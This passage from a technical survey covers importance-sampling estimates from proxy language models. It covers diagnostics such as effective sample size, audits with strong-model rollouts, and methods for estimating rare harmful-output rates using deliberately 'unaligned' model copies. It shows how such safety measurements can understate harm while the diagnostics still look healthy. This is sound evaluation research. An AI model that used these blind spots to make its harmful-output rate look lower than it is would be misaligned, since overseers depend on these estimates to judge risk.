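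The check also responds to ordinary weight collapse, where the heavy texts belong to a continuous tail. Under the log-normal model with 0.05 nats per token, more than 90% of batches of three 200-token rollouts have an average weight below 0.1, compared with fewer than 2% of batches of three 10-token rollouts. The ESS alarm for batches of three went off in 74% of cases at 200 tokens and 10% at 10 tokens. In the earlier example where the program chose the wrong candidate, both candidates had a perfect ESS, but their average weights were 0.10 and 1.00.

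Three rollouts are still too few for the inequality to prove anything, but a program can pool weights from different candidates and prompts because the expected average is 1 for all of them. It should also keep the separate averages, since one very large weight from one candidate can hide a shortfall in the others.

### How the average can mislead

Self-normalising removes the evidence because it divides every weight by the batch average, which makes the new average always 1. Subtracting the largest log weight, as programs often do for numerical stability, has a similar effect unless the program adds it back. A developer using the check has to record the average before either step.

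Truncated sampling changes the expected value of the weights. Top-p and top-k sampling remove the least likely tokens at each position and rescale the rest. Suppose the proxy and the strong model are identical, but the proxy's sampler removes 1% of the probability at every position. Over 200 tokens, only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of the strong model's texts contain no removed token. If the program computes the weights from the proxy's truncated probabilities, the weights average 0.13, and the shortfall from 1 is the missing 87%. If it uses the proxy's original probabilities by mistake, every weight is 1 and the check passes. When developers also plan to run the strong model with truncation, they need to truncate both distributions before comparing them. The temperature used for scoring must also match the one used for sampling.

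An average near 1 can also be a coincidence. If 999 rollouts have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 900, the average is 0.9999, but the ESS is only 1.2. Setting every weight above some limit $c$ to zero before averaging removes this ambiguity, because the average then estimates the share of the strong model's texts whose weight is at most $c$. With a limit of 10, the estimate for this batch is 0.10.

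Even then, the check can't detect a small missing share. If the proxy misses 1% of the strong model's texts, the expected average weight is 0.99. If the ordinary weights have a standard deviation of 1, roughly what one would expect from ten-token rollouts at 0.05 nats per token, the average over 1,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.03, so a shortfall of 0.01 is too small to detect. The shortfall would reach two standard errors only with about 40,000 rollouts. An average of 0.1 is therefore strong evidence of a failure, while an average of 1 mostly rules out large gaps.

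### Causal Judge Evaluation

The most detailed test of these weights on language models comes from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They wanted to compare several chatbots using responses that only one of them had written. Their data are 4,961 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models. Five *policies*, each a model with a system prompt, answered every prompt:

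- *Base* is Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a standard prompt. It plays the part of the proxy.
- *Clone* is the same model with the same prompt and a different random seed.
- *Premium* is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.
- *Parallel universe* is the 70-billion model with an unusual prompt, which asks it to imagine several responses and choose the one that helps the user most.
- *Unhelpful* is the 70-billion model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

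GPT-5 scored every response, and Landesberg and Narayan treated these scores as the truth. They also had a much cheaper model score the responses, and adjusted its scores to match GPT-5's on a sample of them. They then estimated each policy's average score, mainly by reweighting the base policy's responses or by using fresh responses from the policy itself. They ran each estimator 1,250 times, varying the random seed, sample size and number of GPT-5 scores.

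The raw weights ranged from $10^{-130}$ to $10^2$, and the ESS was below 1% for every policy except the clone. Landesberg and Narayan therefore smoothed the weights by fitting increasing and decreasing functions of the proxy model's score to them. They combined these functions with a constant weight of 1 to minimise variance, then rescaled the result to average 1. Responses with the same score then get about the same weight, even if their probabilities differ greatly.

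| Policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, smoothed weights | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Value estimates from the smoothed weights put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Raw self-normalised weights got 38% right, and the best method with fresh responses got 94%. Yet the smoothed weights look excellent by the usual standards. The tail index also improved, with the Hill estimates for the three mismatched policies, converted to the $k$ scale, falling from between 1.8 and 7.7 to below 0.1.

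The smoothing probably explains most of this. An ESS of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the weighted estimate can differ from the base policy's plain average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the scores. The smoothed estimates for different policies are therefore all close to that average, and small random differences decide their order. This would also explain why smoothing reduced the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, about as low as with fresh responses. That measure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the others are probably similar enough in quality for the base policy's average to be a good guess for each.

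In the experiment, ESS gave a clear and correct warning on the raw weights. The warning disappeared because the researchers changed the weights, and no processing of the weights can add texts that the base policy didn't write. The failure also wasn't entirely silent, because the smoothed estimates' 95% intervals were so wide that they contained the truth 99% of the time. Their interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the truth, was about ten times worse than with fresh responses.

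### The coverage bound and the 0.70 gate

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Let $T$ be a set of texts that matter for the policy under test, with probability $\alpha$ under that policy and $\beta$ under the policy that wrote the samples. For $n$ samples and the plain weighted estimate,

$$\mathrm{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma_T\, \alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\, \sqrt{1 + \chi^2_T}$$

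Here $\chi^2_T$ is the chi-square divergence between the two policies within $T$, and $\sigma_T$ is the smallest random noise in the score of any text in $T$. The texts in $T$ make up a share $\beta$ of the samples and have an average weight of $\alpha/\beta$, so they contribute at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2 = \alpha^2/\beta$ to the mean squared weight. Each weight multiplies the noise in its text's score, so large weights make the estimate noisier. In the opening example, if $T$ is the set of missing texts, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is $0.9/0.001 = 900$, so the standard error is at least 900 times what noise alone would produce.

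The bound is useful only if scores are noisy. GPT-5 may score the same response differently each time, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one always gives the same result. For such a program, $\sigma_T$ is zero, and the bound only requires the standard error to be at least zero, which is always true.

To apply the bound, a developer has to choose $T$. Landesberg and Narayan use the average surprisal of a text, which is its negative log-probability per token under the policy being tested. They find the level that 90% of that policy's own responses stay below, and call the share of the base policy's responses that also stay below it *target-typicality coverage* (TTC). They recommend relying on weighted estimates only if the TTC is at least 0.70, and only the clone meets this threshold. They set the threshold for about 5,000 samples and differences of about 0.02 between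 policies.

Under the paper's own bound, however, low TTC explains little of the error. Since $\alpha$ is 0.9 by construction, the coverage term $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is 1.3 for the parallel-universe policy, 1.8 for the unhelpful one and 2.1 for the premium one. The paper puts the full inflation of the standard error at 60.5, 37.6 and 23.8 for the same policies, so the policy with the best coverage has the highest total. The remaining inflation must come from $\chi^2_T$, the mismatch among texts that count as typical.

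The TTC can also miss the failure it is meant to detect, because it measures whether the proxy's texts are plausible under the strong model, not whether the proxy produces all the kinds of text that the strong model does. In the opening example, the strong model assigns each of the proxy's texts a tenth of the probability that the proxy does. Over 200 tokens, that factor of ten changes the surprisal by only 0.012 nats per token. If the missing texts are about as predictable as the others, roughly 90% of the proxy's texts count as typical, and the proxy easily passes the 0.70 gate.

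### A clone with an ESS of 26%

Every weight for the clone should be exactly 1, because it is the same model with the same prompt. Its raw ESS of 26% must therefore come from errors in the probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan obtained these probabilities from a commercial service and suggest causes including differences in tokenisation, rounding errors that add up over a response, and variation between identical requests. Under the log-normal model, an ESS of 26% corresponds to a typical error of 1.2 nats in the log-probability of a whole response, enough to change a weight by a factor of about 3.

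Such errors also affect the unit-mean check. If they average zero on the log scale, they raise the expected average weight from 1 to $e^{0.67} \approx 1.95$. A proxy that misses half of the strong model's texts could then have an average weight close to 1. Before using the check, a developer should run it with the strong model in both roles. Any weight other than 1 in that test comes from a scoring error. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend sending the same text several times and rejecting the service if the probabilities differ by more than a tiny tolerance.

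They acknowledge that they can't fully separate scoring errors from poor coverage in the main experiment. A simulation with exact weights is better evidence that coverage matters on its own. The simulation used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. When the two distributions differed moderately or strongly, the TTC fell from above 0.8 to below 0.01 as the sequences got longer, and the weighted estimate's typical error rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error with fresh samples stayed near 0.01 at every length.

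### How far the benchmark generalises

The conclusion that raw weights fail on complete chatbot responses probably generalises. It agrees with the theory for long texts, and the premium policy closely matches a proxy setting, because a 70-billion-parameter model writes the samples for a 405-billion-parameter one. The 0.70 gate has much weaker support. The paper reports diagnostics for only four policies, and the TTC is 79.6% for the clone and 49.4% or lower for the others. Any threshold between those two values would have separated them equally well. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a moderately good proxy, which is the case where a developer would need a threshold.

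The tasks also differ, since Landesberg and Narayan make one estimate per policy from thousands of prompts, while ETS-IS makes one per candidate from three rollouts. They also assume that generating text takes few resources and scoring it takes many, so following their advice to use fresh responses adds little work. A proxy is used precisely because generating text with the strong model takes many resources. They accept that weights may still work for short outputs and near-identical policies, which is consistent with the better results from weighting single reasoning steps.

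### Auditing the estimate with a few strong-model rollouts

A developer who can't afford fresh rollouts for every estimate may still be able to afford some. The simplest audit has the strong model write $m$ rollouts and compares their average score with the proxy's estimate. To detect an error of size $\Delta$ with 80% probability, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the audit needs about

$$m \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

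rollouts, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For scores of 0 or 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so $m$ is at most about $2/\Delta^2$. The formula assumes that the proxy's estimate has little random error of its own.

Large errors take few rollouts to detect. In the opening example, the proxy's estimate is 0.80 and the true value is 0.26. Suppose the developer samples eight rollouts from the strong model and raises an alarm if three or fewer succeed. If the estimate were right, the chance of a false alarm would be 1%. Because the true value is 0.26, the alarm goes off 87% of the time. Smaller errors take many more rollouts to detect, nearly 200 for an error of 0.1 and about 4,900 for an error of 0.02.

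If a program steers many answers, the developer can spread these rollouts across them. In ETS-IS, the proxy runs 135 rollouts per answer. The strong model could add one for a randomly chosen candidate, and the developer could test whether the differences between its results and the proxy's estimates average zero. Each estimate comes from only three rollouts, so the differences are noisier. Detecting an average error of 0.1 would take about 260 answers if the three rollouts are weighted equally, and about 390 if one dominates each estimate.

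Landesberg and Narayan use this kind of audit to test whether their adjusted proxy scores remain accurate for each policy. They recommend 50 to 200 trusted scores per policy. In their experiment, the clone, premium and parallel-universe policies passed, but the unhelpful policy failed because its proxy scores averaged 0.31 too high. In a separate test on programming problems, the audit detected a much smaller error of 0.065 when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs.

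They also point out that the main weakness is that an average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. In steering, an estimator that is too high for half of the candidates and too low for the other half would pass the audit but still lead to bad choices. Separate averages for high and low estimates, or for different kinds of prompts, would reveal some of these errors but require more rollouts.

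### Scoring the strong model's own texts

If the proxy also scores the same rollouts, their weights directly show how often the strong model writes texts that the proxy almost never writes. In the opening example, a single rollout from the strong model has a 90% chance of being the missing kind, and a rollout of that kind is easy to notice because its weight is 900,000.

The next table compares the two kinds of audit. If the proxy misses a share $a$ of the strong model's texts, the resulting error in a score between 0 and 1 is at most $a$. The middle column gives the number of rollouts needed to detect an error of size $a$ from 0-or-1 scores, and the last column gives the number needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one missing text.

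| Share of texts missing | Rollouts needed, comparing scores | Rollouts needed, inspecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | 49 | 14 |
| 10% | 196 | 29 |
| 5% | 784 | 59 |
| 1% | 19,600 | 299 |

Inspecting the weights takes much less work for small shares, but it can flag wording differences that don't affect the score. Both audits use the same rollouts, so there is little reason not to run both.

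Whether a weight counts as large depends on the batch size. A developer can apply the condition of Beh and colleagues by counting how many of the strong model's texts have a weight above the number of proxy rollouts. In the 200-token illustration with three rollouts per candidate, about 98% of the texts do, so a few texts would be enough to show that the setting can't work.

Some programs already have suitable texts. ETS-IS has its candidate blocks, which the small proxy could score with little compute. Their average log weight estimates the KL divergence for one block. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence would be 6.4 nats for a 128-token block, which suggests about 19 nats for the 384 tokens after the first block. GSI has the strong model's replacement drafts, but these come from steps where the proxy did badly, so they would probably overstate the mismatch.

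Chemists have a similar check for networks that generate arrangements of molecules. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) pairs the ESS with a test of whether the generated samples reach every region found in a fixed reference set. That set comes from a separate method, so the test can't reveal regions that method missed. The strong model's own rollouts are a better reference because they come from the exact distribution of interest.

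Zhao and colleagues show that the source of the samples can change which method looks best. They trained several models to imitate a target distribution of toxic stories and measured the KL divergence in both directions. On the trained models' own samples, PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, had the lowest divergence, 0.98 against 1.11 for their contrastive method. On samples from the target, the order reversed, with 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for the contrastive method. One would expect this pattern if PPO leaves out part of the target, because its own samples can't reveal what is missing.

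### Bounding the answer from both sides

Zhao and colleagues also combine the two kinds of samples into bounds on an unknown total. Let $w(x)$ be the target's unnormalised probability divided by the proxy's, and let $Z$ be the total that normalises the target. For a batch of $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w(x_i)\right] \;\le\; \log Z \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\Big(w(x^{*}) + \sum_{i=2}^{K} w(x_i)\Big)\right]$$

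The texts $x_i$ come from the proxy, and $x^{*}$ is one exact sample from the target. The lower bound tends to be too low because the proxy's batches usually lack heavy samples. In the upper bound, on the right, the exact sample is likely to be heavy if the proxy covers the target poorly, which raises the average. Both bounds approach $\log Z$ as $K$ grows. Zhao and colleagues also prove them for sequential Monte Carlo, where the program must keep a copy of the exact sample's partial text at every resampling step.

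When the target is the strong model itself, $Z$ is 1 and $\log Z$ is 0, so the left side is closely related to the unit-mean check. In the opening example with 1,000 rollouts, the log of the average weight is typically $-2.3$. Replacing one rollout with a text from the strong model usually raises it to $+6.8$.

The bounds are more useful when $Z$ is unknown, as it is for the value of a partial text. The weights then include the exponentiated reward, and with ETS-IS's settings an exact sample is in practice a successful completion by the strong model. In the earlier example, the program preferred candidate B although candidate A was better. Replacing one of A's three rollouts with a successful strong-model completion typically raises A's estimated value from 2,225 to about 662,000. The same change typically raises B's from 7,343 to about 14,700. A's range contains all of B's, so the rollouts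 give no basis for preferring B.

The bounds hold on average over many runs, so the pair from a single run can be misleading. But a small average gap is positive evidence of accuracy, which neither the ESS nor k-hat can provide. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap limits the KL divergence in both directions between the target distribution and the distribution of the text that the method selects from its batch.

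One test of the bounds used a small story-writing model. The target was stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. With samples from the original model, simple importance sampling generally found no such story in batches of up to 2,048, and the lower bound failed. With a proxy trained for the task, the two bounds nearly met after far fewer samples. The exact samples were hard to get, since the original model sometimes had to write hundreds of thousands of stories to produce one.

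The upper bound also depends on which exact samples the developer draws. If the proxy misses 5% of the strong model's texts, about 19 out of 20 exact samples come from the part it covers, and the gap looks small if the developer draws only those. To have a 95% chance of finding the problem, the developer needs 59 exact samples, the same number as when inspecting the weights. If the proxy misses only a kind of text that the strong model writes once in 10,000 rollouts, the developer needs about 30,000.

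## Estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs

The value of a prompt can be the probability that the strong model answers it harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even tiny probabilities matter at scale: if a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model gives about one harmful answer a day. Measuring that rate to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 million answers.

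Importance sampling can reduce this number. The proxy here is usually a copy of the strong model, altered to give harmful answers more often, rather than a smaller model used to save compute. The importance weights are the same ratios as before.

### What the altered copy has to match

Let $\mu$ be the true rate of harmful answers and $r$ the share of the proxy's answers that are harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the plain estimate into two parts:

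$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2_E}{r}\right]$$

$\chi^2_E$ is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful answers. It is zero only if the proxy raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor. For a given $\chi^2_E$, the relative error shrinks as $r$, the share of the proxy's answers that are harmful, rises. With $r = 0.5$ and $\chi^2_E = 1$, 1,000 samples from the proxy give a relative error of 5.5%, whatever the target model's true rate of harmful answers. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 samples taken directly from the target model give a relative error of 316%.

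An altered copy may favour some kinds of harmful answer and neglect others. Suppose the strong model gives one kind once in a million answers and another kind ten times in a million, so the true rate is 11 in a million. The altered copy gives the first kind half of the time and the second once in a billion. A batch of 1,000 rollouts then typically contains about 500 harmful answers, all of the first kind and each with a weight of 0.000002. The estimate is about one in a million, which is 11 times too low, yet its standard error is only 3%.

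All the monitors that use the proxy's samples miss this error. The ESS is about 500 both for the whole batch and for the harmful answers alone, which is the maximum. The largest weights are all 2, so there is no heavy tail. Even the unit-mean check passes, because the batch still covers 99.999% of the strong model's output. An audit using the strong model's own rollouts would need about 91,000, on average, to find one harmful answer.

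### Comparing 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 direct ones

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). A judge model decided whether each answer was harmful. They first sampled 10,000 answers to every request directly from each model. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

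| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Requests with none in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | about 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | about 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | about 113 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | about 228 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | about 257 |

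Their proxy has three settings: how strongly the copy differs from the original, how much of the original's probability is mixed in at each token, and how many tokens pass before the original takes over. The last two limit the weights. If half of each token's probability comes from the original, each token before the switch multiplies the weight by at most 2, and each token after it multiplies the weight by 1. With a switch after 20 tokens, the largest possible weight is 2^20, or about a million.

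Angell and colleagues chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used one proxy per model for all the requests. The selection procedure, the cross-entropy method, favors proxies that give high probability to the harmful answers in a weighted trial batch. A kind of answer missing from the trial batch therefore can't influence the choice.

With 1,000 samples per request, most weighted estimates were close to the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They found similar reductions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with larger reductions when the behaviour was rarer. For every model, the chosen settings also gave a lower squared error than the alternatives they tried.

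This is good evidence for rates of about 1 in 1,000 or more. Below that, the direct estimates are too noisy for a strict test. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of samples would contain only one harmful answer on average. The paper doesn't report the effective sample size, a tail index or the average raw weight, so readers can't tell how many harmful samples each estimate effectively depends on.

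### When direct sampling finds no harmful answer

The comparison leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, that is about four fifths of the requests, including those with the lowest rates, where importance sampling is most needed. These requests could still have provided a partial test. Finding no harmful answer in 10,000 answers rules out rates above 0.03% with 95% confidence, so it can reveal a weighted estimate that is far too high, though not one that is too low.

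Leaving out requests for which direct sampling finds no harmful answers also distorts the comparison near the lowest rate that direct sampling can detect. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, direct sampling finds a harmful answer for only about 18% of requests. Only those requests enter the comparison, and their direct estimates are at least five times too high.

Some of the paper's estimates are too low to check by direct sampling. For one request, the estimated rate for Phi-4 is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, or about one harmful answer in 200 billion. For a reworded version of the same request, the estimate is 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher. Rewording may really have such a large effect, but the gap could also arise if the proxy missed the most likely harmful answers to the original wording.

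Angell and colleagues checked the high estimates. In 100 direct samples per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. They also report that 500 weighted samples give a non-zero estimate for more requests than 1,000 direct samples do. This comparison shows that the proxy finds harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are, because any positive estimate counts.

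Errors in these estimates can carry over to forecasts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a rate of at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. If one request in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, the probability for 1,000 new requests is 63%, but estimates that miss half of the requests above $\tau$ would give a forecast of 39%. Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts by splitting 7,725 reworded requests into two groups and predicting the second from the first. They estimated the rates in both groups with importance sampling, so the test would not detect an underestimate common to both.

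### Tests with known answers

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring tiny probabilities with a large number of direct samples. Wu and Hilton randomized the input instead of the output, feeding random token sequences to three small models and estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next position. About 4.3 billion inputs per model and input type provided reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 model calls.

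Importance sampling was more accurate than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate into its tail. However, Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, as some were, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. A developer would not have those answers in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. The best method depended on the penalty for underestimates, and one that tended to overestimate did best when that penalty was much larger, which may suit a safety test. The reference values were also noisy, because a probability of $10^{-9}$ produces only about four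 events in 4.3 billion inputs, for a relative error of 48%.

Yang and colleagues obtained much more precise references by choosing events with a convenient structure. Their main event is that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Instead of waiting for the token to appear, they add up the probability, at each position, that the model writes it for the first time:

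$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<t})\, \mathbf{1}\{v \notin x_{<t}\}\right]$$

Every rollout contributes a positive amount, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events in two of the main settings, the references have relative errors of 0.74% and 1.32%. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, counting events directly would take about 100 billion rollouts to reach a relative error of 10%. The full test covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, including both combinations of tokens and texts that a simple classifier rates as profane.

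### Iterative Unalignment and under-covered events

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The measured ESS controls the strength of the penalty. The method uses the ESS of the whole batch until a tenth of the samples contain the event, then switches to the ESS of only the samples that contain it.

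The second version is more useful for judging a risk estimate, because a proxy that oversamples harmful answers can give a precise estimate even when the ESS of the whole batch is low.

For ten events with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts, about 1,100 weighted samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including proxy training, the method used over 800 times less compute than direct sampling. With only 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ was a factor of about 15.

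The gains were smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, the best saving was 196-fold in samples and 11-fold in compute. For the most common of these events, which had a rate of 0.66%, the method took about 146 times more compute than direct sampling because the proxy had to be trained.

Yang and colleagues measure error in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. Relative squared error would hide the failures that matter most for safety, because an estimate of zero adds only 1 to it, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates, most of which were far too low, showed the largest improvement in relative squared error.

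Yang and colleagues call an event *under-covered* when the proxy gives some of its texts too little probability relative to the original model. Training can cause this by concentrating the proxy on the first ways it finds of producing the event. The other ways then become less likely to appear in later batches, so training gives no sign that they are missing. Yang and colleagues warn that the true divergence can be arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size (ESS) stays high. They therefore use the ESS only as rough feedback and judge the result by the reference probabilities.

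Their results show that importance sampling can work for probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, but they don't show that an estimate that small would be correct for harmful answers. Training needs a signal that increases for every way of producing the event. When the event is a given token, the token's own probability is such a signal. Harmful answers take many forms, and if the signal leaves some of them out, the penalty can't make up for the omission. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with that of Angell and colleagues because the latter needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to obtain for very rare events.

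### What happens when the definition of harm changes

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Angell and colleagues' method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their own method, Weighted Ensemble, takes all its text from the strong model. It periodically groups similar partial texts, makes extra copies in small groups and removes texts from large ones. It adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

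One test estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story. The true rate was about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, based on 13 toxic stories in about a million. Each method could use 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | ESS | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 4,085 | 91.2% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 747 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, groups based on the model's internal state | 752 | 2.9% |

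The version with by far the highest ESS nearly always estimated zero, whereas direct sampling would have done so in about 84% of runs.

In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the same samples. The altered-copy estimate was 3% off for the original threshold. For the lowest threshold, it was $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 58% below the true rate of $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$. That true rate was measured from about 300 toxic stories, so noise in the measurement can't explain the difference. The proxy was tuned to the original definition and rarely wrote stories that only the broader one counts as toxic. The best Weighted Ensemble version was off by 1%. A developer who broadens a definition of harm should therefore tune the proxy again and draw new samples.

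Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples. The altered-copy estimates were 31% and 44% too low in two categories and more than twice the true rate in a third, where the ESS among harmful answers was only 1. This is weak evidence against the approach because the proxy provided no advantage in the first category, where 2.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the strong model's. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a typical error of about 19%.

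### Extrapolating from blended models

Another method from 2026 uses an altered copy without computing importance weights. It blends the two models' scores for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. A setting $\alpha$ controls the blend, from 0 (only the altered copy) to 1 (only the strong model). The method measures the rate of harmful answers at several values of $\alpha$ where they are still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. For example, if the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for the strong model is about 3 in 100,000.

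One test on Qwen3-4B used harmful requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The task was to separate the requests that produced at least one in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. Extrapolation matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts and also did better than importance sampling. This test measures only how well a method ranks requests, so a method that made every rate ten times too low would get the same result.

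Extrapolation keeps one heavily weighted sample from dominating the estimate, but it assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful answer, the blends that often produce harm show almost only the first kind. If a single choice of token determines the kind of answer, fitting the line to rates between about 1% and 33% gives an estimate of roughly 2 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. More rollouts at higher $\alpha$ could test the trend, but here the second kind becomes as common as the first only at about $\alpha = 0.9$. Each kind then makes up about 4 in a million answers, so seeing the change would take hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

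## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

When a monitor flags a value estimate, a developer can draw more rollouts, alter the weights, change the proxy, hand the step to the strong model or withhold the estimate. Some of these responses also change what the monitor measures, so a later reading can look normal even if the estimate hasn't improved.

### Drawing more rollouts

The monitors still work with more rollouts and become more informative, but whether more rollouts also fix the estimate depends on the divergence. In the 10-nat illustration, half of the total weight comes from rollouts that the proxy produces once in 258,000 attempts, so increasing the batch from three rollouts to 300 gives only a 0.1% chance of drawing one. The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis requires about 22,000 rollouts per candidate, and the exact condition of Beh and colleagues requires many more.

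Progress beyond that point may also be slow. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. (The actual error may fall faster.)

The proxy is no longer worth using when sampling directly from the strong model would give a better estimate for the same compute. Under the log-normal model, a proxy rollout in a large batch is worth $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ rollouts from the strong model. If a proxy rollout uses a fifth as much compute, including scoring, it is more efficient only when the divergence is below 0.8 nats, or about 16 tokens at 0.05 nats each. If it uses a tenth as much, the limit is 23 tokens.

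Single reasoning steps are more promising. Geuter and colleagues measured average chi-square divergences of 1.48 and 3.91. At those divergences, bringing the typical error of the average weight down to 10% takes about 150 and 390 drafts, respectively. The largest batches in their experiments had 256 drafts, enough for the lower divergence but not the higher one.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that when the number of samples is fixed, a sample-size requirement limits how far the target distribution may be from the proxy. A developer can meet this limit by tempering the weights, which moves the target closer to the proxy.

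### Clipping and tempering the weights

Clipping replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some limit $c$. Tempering replaces it with $w^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma \ge 1$, which shrinks the ratios between weights. Koblents and Míguez (2012), in *A population Monte Carlo scheme with transformed weights*, use such transformations to keep a few samples from dominating. They prove that the estimates still converge to the right answer as the number of samples grows, but this gives little information about the accuracy of the estimate from a particular batch.

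Suppose the strong model answers a prompt harmfully half the time and the proxy does so 1% of the time. Harmful rollouts have a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$ and the others a weight of $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$. A typical batch of 1,000 proxy rollouts contains ten harmful ones. The table shows the self-normalised estimate of the harmful rate, whose true value is 50%.

| Treatment of the weights | Harmful rollouts' weight | Other rollouts' weight | ESS | Estimated harmful rate |
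|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.505 | 40 | 50% |
| Clip at 5 | 5 | 0.505 | 602 | 9% |
| Temper with $\gamma = 2$ | 7.07 | 0.711 | 600 | 9% |
| Clip at the 100th-largest weight | 0.505 | 0.505 | 1,000 | 1% |

Clipping at 5 raises the ESS fifteenfold and shrinks the estimated standard error from 8 points to 3, but it moves the estimate 41 points away from the truth. The last row follows a rule in *Robust Covariance Adaptation in Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2018), which lowers the $N_T$ largest weights to the smallest value among them. This guarantees an ESS of at least $N_T$, so a program that clips this way always passes an ESS test with a threshold of $N_T$. The same paper notes that the rule erases all differences among those weights, and here it turns the weighted estimate into the proxy's own harmful rate.

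Clipping can also improve the estimate. In the first section's table of four rollouts, lowering the weight of 50 to 1.2, the next-largest weight, moves the estimate from 0.04 to 0.47, close to the true value of 0.475. The ESS rises sharply in both examples, so it can't be used to tell whether clipping made the estimate better or worse.

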